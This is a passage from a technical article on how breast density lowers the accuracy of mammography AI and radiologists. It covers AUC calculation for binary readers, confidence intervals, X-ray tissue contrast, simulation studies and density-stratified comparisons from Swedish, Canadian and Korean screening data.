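Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, derives the formula by counting pairs, each made up of one woman with cancer and one without. A pair is in the right order if the reader recalls only the woman with cancer, which happens with probability sensitivity × specificity. Because a yes-or-no reader gives only two scores, the pair is tied if the reader recalls both women or neither, and a tie counts as half. Adding the probability of the right order to half the probability of a tie gives the formula.

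The other way is to assume a shape for the curve and fit it through the point. Under the normal model with equal standard deviations, one point is enough to find d:

d = Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) + Φ⁻¹(specificity),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage back into a position on the bell curve. At the threshold of 2, this gives 0 + 2 = 2 for fatty breasts and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 for dense breasts, the true distances.

The two methods give very different results. The last column uses the Swedish radiologists in CSAW-CC, who had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 89%:

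| | Fatty breasts, threshold 2 | Dense breasts, threshold 2 | Radiologists in CSAW-CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.739 | 0.766 | 0.775 |
| Equal-variance normal curve | 0.921 | 0.856 | 0.877 |

In the invented example, the straight lines even reverse the order of the categories. The point for fatty breasts lies far to the left, where the true curve is still rising steeply, so a straight line from there to the top right corner cuts off a large area. The point for dense breasts lies further along its curve, so its line cuts off less. A difference in how readily readers recall women can therefore be mistaken for a difference in how well they see cancers.

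Muschelli objects that the straight lines include combinations of sensitivity and specificity that the reader never produced and could reach only by recalling some women at random. Muschelli prefers a stepped curve, which gives ties no credit and has an area of sensitivity × specificity. This lowers the AUC further, to 0.59 for the Swedish radiologists. It is not always clear which version a program uses. On one small data set, two commands in the statistics program Stata gave Muschelli AUCs of 0.604 and 0.364.

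A fitted curve avoids this problem but depends on an assumption that a single point cannot test. For the Swedish radiologists, Mastrianni and colleagues assumed that the spread of the cancer scores grows with their distance from the healthy scores in the same proportion as it does for the AI. This gave an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.877 under equal standard deviations. They argue for the assumption on the grounds that the AI and the radiologists interpret the same images and that published AI curves resemble those of human readers. Their argument is plausible, but the assumption builds a similarity between radiologists and AI into the result.

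The assumed shape of the ROC curve matters less when sensitivity and specificity are about equal. Both were close to 77% in American data from Emory University, where Mastrianni and colleagues also obtained an AUC of 0.847 by using the shape of the AI's curve. The equal-variance model gives the same figure. Screening programmes have much higher specificity than this, so the choice of shape matters most there.

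When radiologists have given only yes-or-no decisions, it is safer to set the AI's threshold so that its false positive rate within a density category matches theirs, and then compare sensitivities. This requires no assumption about the radiologists' ROC curve.

### How uncertain the estimates are

An AUC from a study is an estimate, and its standard error is the typical amount by which such estimates miss the true value because of chance in which women the study includes. For a stratified AUC it is approximately

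SE = √(V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀),

where n₁ is the number of cancers in the category and n₀ the number of healthy women. V₁ is the variance of the shares described earlier (for each cancer, the share of healthy women with a lower score). V₀ is the corresponding variance for healthy women.

In the dense category of the example, V₁ and V₀ are both 0.034. With 60 cancers and 5,000 healthy women, the cancers contribute almost 99% of the total variance, and including ten times as many healthy women would hardly reduce it. The precision of a screening study therefore depends mainly on the number of cancers, so a study of 50,000 mammograms can still be imprecise if it includes few of them.

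The table gives 95% confidence intervals around the AUC of 0.856 with 5,000 healthy women. An interval calculated this way would contain the true AUC in about 95% of repeated studies.

| Method | 20 cancers | 60 cancers | 200 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 0.775–0.936 | 0.809–0.902 | 0.830–0.882 |
| Hanley–McNeil formula | 0.751–0.960 | 0.795–0.916 | 0.822–0.889 |
| Upper bound on the variance | 0.702–1.000 | 0.767–0.945 | 0.807–0.904 |

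The first row uses the example's distributions, which are unknown in a real study. The other two rows need only the AUC and the numbers of women, so readers can apply them to published results. With many healthy women, the Hanley–McNeil variance is about A²(1 − A)/((1 + A)n₁), where A is the AUC. The upper bound is A(1 − A) divided by the smaller of n₁ and n₀. It holds for any continuous distribution of scores, so it is very cautious. Lotfinia and colleagues use both methods to re-examine published differences between patient groups.

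With any of these methods, the estimates are usually least certain for categories A and D, because both are small and A also has the lowest risk of cancer. With the distributions in the example, the 78 cancers in category D of the British cohort would give an AUC with a margin of error of ±0.04.

Researchers with access to the individual scores can use DeLong's method, which estimates V₁ and V₀ directly from the data, or the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the study's cases and recalculates the AUC each time. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports intervals from 2,000 bootstrap samples and checks them against DeLong's. That study treats each mammographic view as a separate prediction. Views of the same woman tend to resemble each other, so four images of one woman carry less information than one image from each of four women. In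 the chest X-ray data, Lotfinia and colleagues found that the AUC differences expected by chance were typically 15% larger when they resampled whole patients than when they treated every image as independent.

Requiring a minimum number of pairs is a weak safeguard against calculating an AUC from too few positive or negative cases. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) calculates AUCs within each group of patients before averaging them, for the same reason one would stratify by density. It includes any group with at least 30 pairs of a positive and a negative case, so a group with one positive case and 30 negative ones would qualify.

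### Testing whether accuracy changes with density

The two categories of the example contain different women, so the standard error of the difference between their AUCs is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

The true difference in AUC is 0.066. With 20 cancers in each category, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.050, and a study would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The chance rises to 62% with 60 cancers in each category and 98% with 200. Small studies will therefore often report "no significant difference" when there is a real loss of this size.

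The more categories a study compares, the more likely it is to find a difference by chance. If an AI were equally accurate in four categories with 60 cancers each, the highest and lowest AUCs would still differ by about 0.05 on average. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all other patients and applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With four comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.0125 instead of 0.05.

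A test for trend can be more powerful because it uses the order of the categories. Suppose the AUCs from A to D are 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, with standard errors of 0.025, 0.012, 0.012 and 0.025. No two differ significantly, not even A and D. But a straight line fitted to all four, with more weight on the more precise values, falls by 0.02 per category with a standard error of just under 0.01, which is significant (p = 0.04). The test detects a steady rise or fall, so it could miss an AI that does worst in the middle categories.

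Researchers can also model the scores themselves. The average scores in the example follow the equation

score = 2 × cancer + 1 × dense − 0.5 × cancer × dense,

where "cancer" and "dense" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The coefficient of 1 is the score shift among healthy women. The last term is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of cancer on the score depends on density, and it is what reduces d from 2 to 1.5. A significant coefficient for density alone would show only that dense breasts get different scores. To show that discrimination changes, a study has to test the interaction or compare the ROC curves directly. Janes and Pepe separate density adjustment from *ROC regression*, which models how the curve itself changes with a covariate.

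An AI's advantage over radiologists may also change with density, which is another interaction. For example, the AI's AUC might be 0.03 higher than the radiologists' in both fatty and dense breasts, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.02 respectively. The advantage would be statistically significant only in fatty breasts, even though it is the same size in both. A study that tests each category separately might therefore report that the AI helps only in fatty breasts. The right test compares the two advantages, whose difference here is zero.

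A test can miss a real difference in accuracy, so a non-significant result doesn't show that accuracy is equal. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore report the smallest difference their test could detect. In the hospital where no model had a significant racial difference in AUC, the median difference was 0.060, and about 0.046 would be expected by chance. A difference had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for the number of models. That threshold is larger than the 0.066 difference between fatty and dense breasts in the example.

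## Why dense tissue makes cancer harder to distinguish

The AUC within a density category falls when the scores of women with cancer and healthy women move closer together. This happens in dense breasts partly because a tumour and the fibroglandular tissue around it absorb X-rays almost equally, which makes them hard to tell apart in the image. The way developers train AI systems and differences between the cancers in dense and fatty breasts may also lower the AUC.

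### Contrast between tumour and normal tissue

A mammogram records how much of an X-ray beam passes through each part of the breast. The share that passes through a layer of thickness t is

e^(−μt),

where μ, the attenuation coefficient, measures how strongly the tissue absorbs and scatters X-rays. *Effect of optical blurring of X-ray source on breast tomosynthesis image quality* uses values of 0.0264 per mm for fat and 0.0372 per mm for fibroglandular tissue, at an X-ray energy of 30 kiloelectronvolts (keV). If a centimetre of fibroglandular tissue takes the place of a centimetre of fat, about 10% fewer X-rays get through and that part of the image looks whiter.

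Tumours seem to absorb slightly more x-rays than fibroglandular tissue, but the difference is so small that researchers have had trouble measuring it. In *Measurement of breast-tissue x-ray attenuation by spectral imaging* (2018), Fredenberg, Willsher and colleagues compared 27 tumour samples with 7 samples of fibroglandular tissue. Individual samples varied widely, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In *Characterization of breast tissues in density and effective atomic number basis* (2023), Vrbaški, Arana Peña and colleagues scanned tissue from five mastectomies and found average densities of 0.90 g/cm³ for fat, 0.96 for fibroglandular tissue and 1.07 for tumours.

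An FDA team, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, simulated tumours with 1.0, 1.06 and 1.1 times the density of glandular tissue. With the coefficients above, a tumour 10 mm thick would have these effects:

| Tumour density relative to glandular tissue | Fewer X-rays than through fat | Fewer X-rays than through fibroglandular tissue | Extra fibroglandular tissue that would look the same |
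|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10% | 0% | 0 mm |
| 1.06 | 12% | 2% | 2 mm |
| 1.10 | 14% | 4% | 3 mm |

The last column matters because a mammogram projects the full thickness of the breast onto a flat image. A tumour of relative density 1.06 inside fibroglandular tissue changes the image's brightness only as much as replacing 2 mm of fat with fibroglandular tissue anywhere above or below it. Normal tissue easily varies that much from one spot to the next, so brightness alone cannot identify the tumour.

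Contrast is somewhat better in a real mammogram than in the table because the X-rays have lower energy, which makes the differences between tissues larger. For a typical 28-kilovolt beam, *Maximum-likelihood estimation of glandular fraction for mammography* calculates an effective energy of about 21 to 22 keV.

### Anatomical noise

Variation in brightness that comes from normal tissue is called anatomical noise. Researchers describe it with a power spectrum, which shows how strongly brightness varies at each scale. In mammograms the spectrum roughly follows a power law,

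P(f) = α/f^β,

where f is the spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats per millimetre. The factor α sets the overall strength of the noise, and β sets how steeply it rises towards coarser patterns. In clinical mammograms β is about 3. Patterns that repeat every 10 mm then have 1,000 times the power of patterns that repeat every 1 mm, or about 32 times the amplitude. Anatomical noise is therefore strong at the scale of a typical tumour mass and weak at the scale of a small speck.

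A breast's overall anatomical noise depends on α as well as the exponent. *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials* (2024) compared two types of simulated breast, with exponents of 2.52 and 3.32. The type with the lower exponent had more anatomical noise, contrary to the common belief that a low exponent means little noise.

Quantum noise, the random variation that arises because only a limited number of X-ray photons reach each pixel, matters more for fine detail. The variation largely averages out over the thousands of pixels a mass covers, but a speck may cover only a few. *A virtual imaging study of microcalcification detection performance in digital breast tomosynthesis* cites measurements in which quantum noise made up a substantial share of the total noise for patterns finer than about 3 mm.

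### Masses, calcifications and distorted tissue

Breast cancer can appear on a mammogram in several ways. A mass is a compact lump. Calcifications are tiny grains of calcium, which absorb far more X-rays than soft tissue and can therefore show through a dense background if they are large enough. In architectural distortion, the cancer pulls the surrounding strands of tissue towards a point, often without a visible lump. This disturbed pattern is hard to notice where many normal strands cross.

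Yamamuro, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of breast density on the missed lesion rate*, built an artificial breast to measure how much density alone affects detection. It was 20 mm thick, and they could vary the share of fibroglandular-like material by weight. They put simulated lesions on it and asked five radiological technologists to rate 50 images with a lesion and 50 without, for each lesion type and density. The average AUCs were:

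| Lesion | 25% density | 50% density | 75% density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses, about 5 mm | 0.857 | 0.703 | 0.533 |
| Calcifications, 0.1 mm | 0.860 | 0.656 | 0.574 |
| Spiculated lesions, 10 mm | 0.910 | 0.778 | 0.770 |

At 75% density, the technologists did little better than guessing on masses. The lesions lay on the artificial breast without replacing any of its tissue, so they absorbed about the same amount of X-rays at every density. The drop in performance must therefore come mainly from the background.

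Of the three, spiculated lesions, which have lines radiating from a centre, most resemble architectural distortion. Their AUC barely changed between 50% and 75% density. Yamamuro and colleagues point out that the noise at the scale of these lesions was also similar at the two densities, though they had to extrapolate their measurements to that scale. The spiculated lesions were also twice as wide as the masses, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of shape and size.

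Tomosynthesis, often called 3D mammography, reduces the overlap of tissue in the image. The machine takes a series of low-dose images from different angles, and a computer combines them into thin slices. This separates a tumour from tissue above and below it, but a tumour surrounded by fibroglandular tissue still has little contrast with that tissue within the slice. Each image receives only part of the dose, so quantum noise is a larger problem than in an ordinary mammogram, especially for small calcifications.

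Payne and colleagues cite a British trial in which tomosynthesis reduced false positives in categories C and D. They also cite a comparison in women with dense breasts, where tomosynthesis had a sensitivity of 39.1%. A shortened MRI examination, which does not rely on X-ray absorption, had a sensitivity of 95.7%. Radiologists therefore missed most of the cancers in the tomosynthesis images, although MRI could detect them.

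### The effect in screening programmes

In both the British cohort and a newer, much larger one, sensitivity in everyday reading fell as breast density rose. The newer cohort, reported in *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance* (Mistry, Walton and colleagues, 2026), included 564,681 women in New South Wales, Australia.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK:** share of women | 17.3% | 46.4% | 26.6% | 9.7% |
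| Sensitivity | 75.0% | 73.5% | 59.8% | 51.3% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| **New South Wales:** share of women | 17.6% | 46.4% | 33.1% | 2.9% |
| Sensitivity | 88.2% | 83.1% | 73.7% | 52.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The Australian sensitivities are calculated from the article's counts of cancers (425 of 482 in category A and 76 of 144 in category D) and differ slightly from the percentages in its abstract. Sensitivities are not comparable between the countries because Australian women are screened every two years instead of every three, which gives interval cancers less time to appear. The programmes also used different density software, and category D is a much smaller group in New South Wales.

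Higher cancer risk explains only a small part of the rise in interval cancers. In New South Wales, the total cancer rate was 1.8 times as high in category D as in A, but the interval cancer rate was 7.4 times as high.

In the British cohort, radiologists were worse at telling cancer from normal tissue in dense breasts. Sensitivity fell, and specificity also fell, from 97.6% in category A to 95.5% in category D. A higher threshold for recall cannot explain both declines, because it would have raised specificity.

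A stricter threshold may explain a small part of the drop in sensitivity between categories C and D in New South Wales. Among women aged 50 to 59 who had attended before, the false positive rate fell from 3.1% to 2.8%. Mistry and colleagues suggest that extremely dense tissue looks so uniform that radiologists see no distinct spot to investigate. Under the equal-variance normal model, a change in threshold this small would lower sensitivity from 70.3% to about 69%, but it fell to 52.9%.

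Women with dense breasts also differ from other women in age and screening history. In New South Wales their average age was 57.9 in category D and 62.5 in A, and 20.4% of the women in D were attending for the first time, compared with 8.2% in A. Sensitivity still fell with density when the researchers separated these groups:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen, age 50–59 | 95.8% | 89.4% | 84.2% | 76.2% |
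| Later screen, age 50–59 | 93.7% | 81.2% | 70.3% | 52.9% |
| Later screen, age 60–69 | 88.9% | 83.4% | 73.8% | 37.1% |
| Later screen, age 70–74 | 87.1% | 87.4% | 79.1% | 45.5% |

The last two figures for category D are rough, because they rest on 35 and 11 cancers. (All the figures in this table count the radiologists' decisions to recall, so they include a few cancers that the follow-up tests then missed.)

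In the table, overall sensitivity was 90% in density category A and 56% in D. If the cancers in A had the same mix of ages and screening rounds as those in D, sensitivity in A would be 93%, and the gap would grow from 34 to 37 percentage points. Differences in age and screening round therefore explain none of the gap.

### Masking in equally dense breasts

The amount of dense tissue is only a rough guide to masking, which also depends on where the tissue lies and what pattern it forms. For *CSAW-M*, Sorkhei, Azavedo and colleagues (2021) therefore asked five radiologists to grade masking directly, using mammograms from more than 10,000 Swedish women. The radiologists compared two images at a time and chose the one in which it was harder to rule out a tumour. A few comparisons placed each image in one of eight levels. If a woman had cancer, the researchers used the image of her other breast,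 so none of the images showed an identified cancer.

They then trained neural networks to predict the masking level and tested whether the predictions could identify women with interval cancers. The better network had an AUC of 0.633, compared with 0.595 for Libra's percent density. These AUCs measure how well images of healthy-looking breasts predict interval cancers, so they are not comparable with AUCs for detecting tumours. The odds of an interval cancer were about 3.2 times as high in the quarter of women with the highest predicted masking as in the quarter with the lowest.

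The advantage over percent density is modest, and the test included only 92 interval cancers. Some of those tumours had probably grown after the screen, so no measure of masking could predict them well. But the result suggests that women with the same percent density can differ in how well their breasts hide a tumour. The networks did not fully capture this difference. They underrated masking in a breast that had little dense tissue but that the radiologists had graded as high in masking, and the researchers suspect that the networks relied too much on general density.

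### Whether AI must lose accuracy too

There is a simple argument that AI must also do worse in dense breasts. Dense tissue removes information about the tumour from the image, and no reader can recover that information from the image, which is all an AI system receives.

Dense tissue hides some of the information about many cancers on a mammogram, but rarely all of it. A tumour may still have a slightly different density, an unusual edge, calcifications or strands of tissue pulled out of place. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Wu, Phang et al., 2019) provides the best evidence that some lesions leave no visible trace. Radiologists in that study used pathology reports to try to mark biopsied lesions on the patients' screening mammograms. In about a third of the examinations, they could not see the lesion, which doctors had found with ultrasound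 or MRI. However, most of the lesions were benign, and the benign ones were more often invisible than the cancers. A lesion that radiologists cannot see may also leave a faint pattern that software could detect.

AI systems differ in whether they receive information beyond the image. Wu and colleagues gave their network two views of each breast, and tissue that overlaps in one view may separate in the other. Radiologists in New South Wales can also consult a woman's screening history. A spot that has grown since the last screen is suspicious even if it looks like normal tissue today. The current mammogram alone cannot show whether a spot has grown, but developers can build a system that compares it with earlier mammograms.

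The conclusion that no reader can recover missing information is correct, but it limits the best possible reader, and current readers may fall well short of that. The best possible reader would score each image x by the likelihood ratio

L(x) = p(x | cancer) / p(x | no cancer),

which says how many times more probable the image is if the woman has cancer than if she does not. No other way of scoring the same images gives a higher ROC curve. If AUC* is the AUC of this ideal reader, and the shortfall is the difference between AUC* and a real reader's AUC, then

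AUC(fatty) − AUC(dense) = [AUC*(fatty) − AUC*(dense)] + [shortfall(dense) − shortfall(fatty)].

The first bracket is the loss that the image imposes. The second depends on the reader and can be negative. An invented example shows the difference:

| | Fatty | Dense | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Current AI | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Improved AI | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

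The current AI's accuracy is 0.09 lower in dense breasts than in fatty ones, and the image accounts for 0.05 of that drop. The improved AI's accuracy drops by only 0.04, because it comes closer to a perfect AI's accuracy in dense breasts than in fatty ones. So although a perfect AI would be less accurate in dense breasts, we can't conclude from this argument that every real AI would be, or by how much.

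Some evidence suggests that AI uses cues that radiologists miss. When Wu and colleagues averaged their network's estimates with a radiologist's, the result was more accurate than either alone, so the two must have made partly different errors. In the studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 45% of interval cancers had received Transpara's highest score. But the software may not have detected the tumours themselves. It might have picked up general signs of risk or masking, like the CSAW-M networks, which could predict some interval cancers from a breast without any visible tumour. Neither result shows whether AI has a greater advantage in dense breasts.

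### Causes specific to AI

AI learns from examples, and few of them are cancers in extremely dense breasts. Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025), in *T-SYNTH*, trained networks on EMBED, a large American collection of mammograms. Their training set had these numbers of images with a marked finding:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 630 | 660 | 33 |

The researchers partly created this contrast themselves. They wanted similar numbers of test images from each category, so they set aside about two thirds of the 98 images in category D. But the full collection also had only 116 images with findings in category A. If a shortage of training images were the main reason AI does poorly in dense breasts, it should do poorly in fatty breasts too. It usually does well in fatty breasts, perhaps because tumours there are so clear that a network needs fewer examples.

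The labels in training data can also depend on what radiologists found. Wu and colleagues took their labels from biopsies within 120 days of the mammogram and treated all other examinations as free of lesions. This method labels most mammograms that preceded interval cancers as normal. In the British cohort, interval cancers made up 25% of all cancers in category A and 49% in category D. An AI trained only on screen-detected cancers would learn from just the 40 of 78 category D cancers that radiologists could see.

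The wrongly labelled examinations would be less than 1% of the "normal" ones in that category, so losing difficult examples probably does more harm than the false labels. Some of the lost examples would be of little use, because the tumour did not yet exist or left no sign on the mammogram. Developers can recover the useful ones by linking mammograms to a cancer registry, as both screening programmes did for their studies.

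In 2019, Wu and colleagues suggested another problem with labels. Their networks estimated separately whether a breast contained a malignant finding and whether it contained a benign one. Both estimates were less accurate in dense breasts, but accuracy fell more for benign findings. One radiologist may dismiss a harmless-looking spot while another orders a biopsy, so the same spot could count as "no finding" or as "benign". The researchers hypothesised that age and density affect how often this happens.

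They did not test the idea, and it is easy to overstate. It concerns only the benign labels, because a biopsy-proven cancer is a cancer regardless of which radiologist ordered the biopsy. Noise in the benign labels could affect cancer detection only indirectly, since the same network learned both tasks.

### Differences in tumour size and type

The cancers themselves may differ between density categories. Sizikova and colleagues found that networks detected larger and denser masses more easily in simulated mammograms. If tumours in dense breasts tended to be smaller at screening, the AUC would fall even without masking. But they could instead be larger, because a tumour that radiologists miss at one screening has time to grow before the next.

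Cancer type also affects detection. Invasive lobular carcinoma often grows in thin strands without forming a compact mass, so it can be hard to see at any breast density. Payne and colleagues show the mammograms of a woman whose lobular cancer measured 120 mm at diagnosis, less than three years after a screen that did not detect it. If such cancers are more common in one density category, tumour type accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. To measure that part, a study would have to compare cancers of the same size and type across categories, with many more cancers in category D than either screening programme had.

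### Simulated mammograms

Simulations can remove several of these causes at once, because researchers decide what each breast contains. Sizikova and colleagues created M-SYNTH, a set of images from 1,200 digital breasts, 300 in each density category. They placed a spiculated mass in half of the breasts and simulated X-rays passing through the tissue. For each combination of density, dose and type of mass, they trained a neural network on 200 images, tuned it on 50 and tested it on 50.

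In most comparisons, the AUC was highest in fatty breasts and lowest in extremely dense ones, even though the labels were certain, the numbers were equal and the masses had the same properties. A network trained on 410 real mammograms from Portugal showed similar trends when tested on the simulated images, though its AUCs were lower overall.

The simulated breasts differed in size as well as density. The extremely dense ones were smaller, and the simulation compressed them to 3.5 cm, compared with 6 cm for fatty ones. A thinner breast has less tissue to overlap, so the experiment may understate the effect of density. The network also shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which discards detail that a commercial system might use. Each test had only 25 images of each kind, which gives an AUC of 0.85 a margin of error of about ±0.11, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single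 comparison.

M-SYNTH also showed that networks were most accurate on the density they had trained on, and that their accuracy fell as the test breasts differed more from the training breasts. An AI trained mostly on categories B and C should lose some accuracy in D for that reason alone.

Wiedeman and colleagues, also at the FDA, extended the method to tomosynthesis. Their networks, which had to mark each lesion's location, found fewer lesions as density rose, both in ordinary mammograms and in flat images made from tomosynthesis. The researchers attribute the difference to density itself because they controlled the other factors, but the control was incomplete. Lesions of 9 mm did not fit into the two denser types of breast, so the fatty and scattered groups had larger lesions on average and 50% more training images.

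The same team tested whether more training data would help with real mammograms. Adding simulated images improved detection, particularly in categories B and D. The gain in D fits the idea that networks are trained on too few dense examples, but B improved even though it was already well represented. When the team cut the real training images to 40% of the original number, detection got worse in categories A and B but not in C and D. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a shortage of examples were limiting detection in dense breasts. Results varied considerably between runs, and the test set had only 31 images with findings in category D.

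On this evidence, masking is the only cause known to be able to produce a large fall in accuracy by itself. In the artificial breast, changing only the density lowered human readers' average AUC from 0.876 to 0.626. Unsuitable training data probably make the fall larger for AI, but the experiments are too small to estimate by how much, and nobody has measured the effect of missing or noisy labels. A developer could estimate how much of the fall comes from training by training the same network on more and more cancers in extremely dense breasts, with labels from a cancer registry, until the accuracy gap between density categories stopped shrinking. The remaining gap would reflect the limits of the image and the network's design, along with any differences between the cancers.

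## AI and radiologist accuracy by density category

Studies from Sweden, Canada and South Korea have measured the accuracy of standalone AI by density category, and all three found it highest in the least dense breasts. The Swedish and Korean studies did the same for radiologists.

The Swedish figures come from CSAW-CC, the set of screening mammograms that Mastrianni and colleagues divided into four density groups with Libra. In *External Testing of a Commercial AI Algorithm for Breast Cancer Detection*, Graham-Knight, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial AI on the mammograms of 136,700 women in British Columbia, where radiologists had graded density by eye. Kwon and colleagues conducted the Korean study of 89,855 women, 143 of whom had cancer. Some of these researchers worked for Lunit, which makes the AI they tested.

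| AUC | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden:** AI | 0.953 | 0.928 | 0.895 | 0.859 |
| One radiologist, fitted curve | 0.924 | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.783 |
| **Canada:** AI | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| **South Korea:** AI, one threshold | 0.87 (A+B) | 0.87 (A+B) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Radiologists, one threshold | 0.82 (A+B) | 0.82 (A+B) | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The values in the Korean rows are not comparable with the others because each comes from a single recall threshold. But in every row, the value is lower for category D than for the least dense group, which is hard to reconcile with DenseBreast-info's claim that density has no adverse effect.

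### The fall in the Swedish data

CSAW-CC contains 873 women aged 40 to 74 with a first breast cancer, and 7,850 women who had no cancer diagnosis during the seven-year screening period. Mastrianni and colleagues treated each screening visit as a separate case and counted it as positive if a cancer was found within 730 days. The AI's score for a visit was the highest score it gave to any of the images. For the radiologist's result, they used the yes-or-no decision of one of the two radiologists who had read the mammogram, to imitate American practice.

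| Radiologist | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 81.8% | 71.8% | 61.2% | 51.9% |
| Specificity | 88.3% | 89.0% | 89.3% | 89.3% |

The radiologist missed 18% of cancers in almost entirely fatty breasts and 48% in extremely dense ones, a fall in sensitivity of 30 percentage points. Specificity rose only from 88.3% to 89.3%, so greater reluctance to recall women with dense breasts explains little of that fall. Under the equal-variance normal model, it would account for 1.4 of the 30 points.

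These figures come from one reader's first opinions. Across all densities, the radiologist flagged 11% of women without cancer, whereas the MASAI trial's radiologists, working without AI, recalled 2.0% of all women. The figures are therefore a better measure of how density affects a single reader than of how many cancers the programme missed.

Mastrianni and colleagues give neither confidence intervals nor cancer counts for the density categories. The counts can be roughly estimated from each category's share of patients and the share of visits with cancer, which was between 3.1 and 3.4% in every category. By this estimate, about 96 of the 873 women with cancer were in category A and 84 in category D. The Hanley–McNeil formula then gives a margin of error of ±0.03 for the AI's AUC of 0.953 in category A and ±0.05 for its AUC of 0.859 in category D. The fall of 0.094 is about three times its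 standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A Norwegian analysis of 200,000 examinations found nearly the same fall, from 0.955 to 0.857, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture*.

The AI's pooled AUC was 0.91. Averaging the AUCs for the four density categories, weighted by each category's estimated share of cancers, gives a density-adjusted AUC of 0.911, so pooling made no visible difference. This AI's scores therefore probably shift less between density categories than those in the invented example, where pooling lowered the AUC by 0.013.

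The radiologist's AUCs are less certain than the AI's because each is estimated from a single operating point, assuming the same curve shape as the AI's. If we instead assume equal standard deviations, the same sensitivities and specificities give AUCs of 0.931, 0.899, 0.860 and 0.819, from the least to the most dense category. The radiologist's AUC still falls with each increase in density, but the total drop is 0.112 rather than 0.141.

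### Whether AI loses less than radiologists

The AI lost 0.094 of AUC between categories A and D, and the radiologist lost 0.141. That looks like evidence that AI copes better with dense tissue. Other ways of measuring the same loss give a different impression:

| Change from A to D | AI | Radiologist, published AUCs | Radiologist, equal-variance curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUC | 0.094 | 0.141 | 0.112 |
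| Growth of the error, 1 − AUC | 3.0 times | 2.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Fall in d | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The error is the share of pairs that a reader puts in the wrong order. It tripled for the AI, from 4.7% to 14.1%, and nearly tripled for the radiologist, from 7.6% to 21.7%. The distance d between the scores of women with and without cancer fell by about the same amount for both. Whose d fell more depends on the curve we assume for the radiologist.

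The two scales give different results because the AI started from a higher AUC, and a given loss of d lowers AUC by less near the top of the AUC scale. If the AI's d had fallen by 0.92, as the radiologist's did, its AUC would have dropped by only 0.106, from 0.953 to 0.847. The AI's higher starting AUC therefore accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the two AUC losses (0.094 and 0.141).

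The number of cancers each reader finds at the same false positive rate would matter more to a screening programme. Mastrianni and colleagues do not report the AI's sensitivity at the radiologist's false positive rate in each category, but their AUCs allow an estimate. At that rate, the AI would find about 88% of cancers in category A and between 61 and 68% in D, depending on the assumed shape of its ROC curve. The radiologist found 82% in A and 52% in D. Sensitivity therefore falls from A to D by an estimated 21 to 27 percentage points for the AI and by 30 for the radiologist.

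Because of sampling error, the data are also compatible with equal AUC losses. With the estimated numbers of cancers, the 0.047 difference between the two losses has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05, depending on how strongly the two readers' results are correlated across samples.

There is better evidence that this AI was more accurate than the radiologist in every density category. Its AUC was higher by 0.029 in category A, 0.047 in B, 0.067 in C and 0.076 in D. Both were less accurate in dense breasts, but the AI's AUC in extremely dense breasts (category D) was still between the radiologist's values for B and C.

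That lead was found with one commercial product. Mastrianni and colleagues tested a different algorithm, which had come second in a public competition, on American mammograms from Emory University. Its AUC was 0.789, compared with 0.847 for the radiologists.

### The Korean comparison at one threshold

Kwon and colleagues also found a smaller fall for AI than for radiologists. They counted an AI result as positive if either breast had a suspicion score of at least 10%, and a radiologist's report as positive if it called for more images or rated a finding above benign. They used a cancer registry to identify which women were diagnosed within 12 months.

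| | A and B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 18 | 66 | 59 |
| **AI:** sensitivity | 77.8% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Specificity | 96.1% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Average of the two | 0.870 | 0.786 | 0.797 |
| Published AUC | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| AUC on an equal-variance curve | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| **Radiologists:** sensitivity | 77.8% | 75.8% | 61.0% |
| Specificity | 86.5% | 77.9% | 74.5% |
| Average of the two | 0.822 | 0.769 | 0.678 |
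| Published AUC | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AUC on an equal-variance curve | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Each published AUC, including the overall figures and those by the software's density grades, equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, rounded to two decimals. That average is the area under an ROC curve made of two straight lines that meet at a single operating point. Lunit's software gives a score from 0 to 100%, which the researchers could have used to draw the AI's full ROC curve, but they evidently used only whether each score reached 10%.

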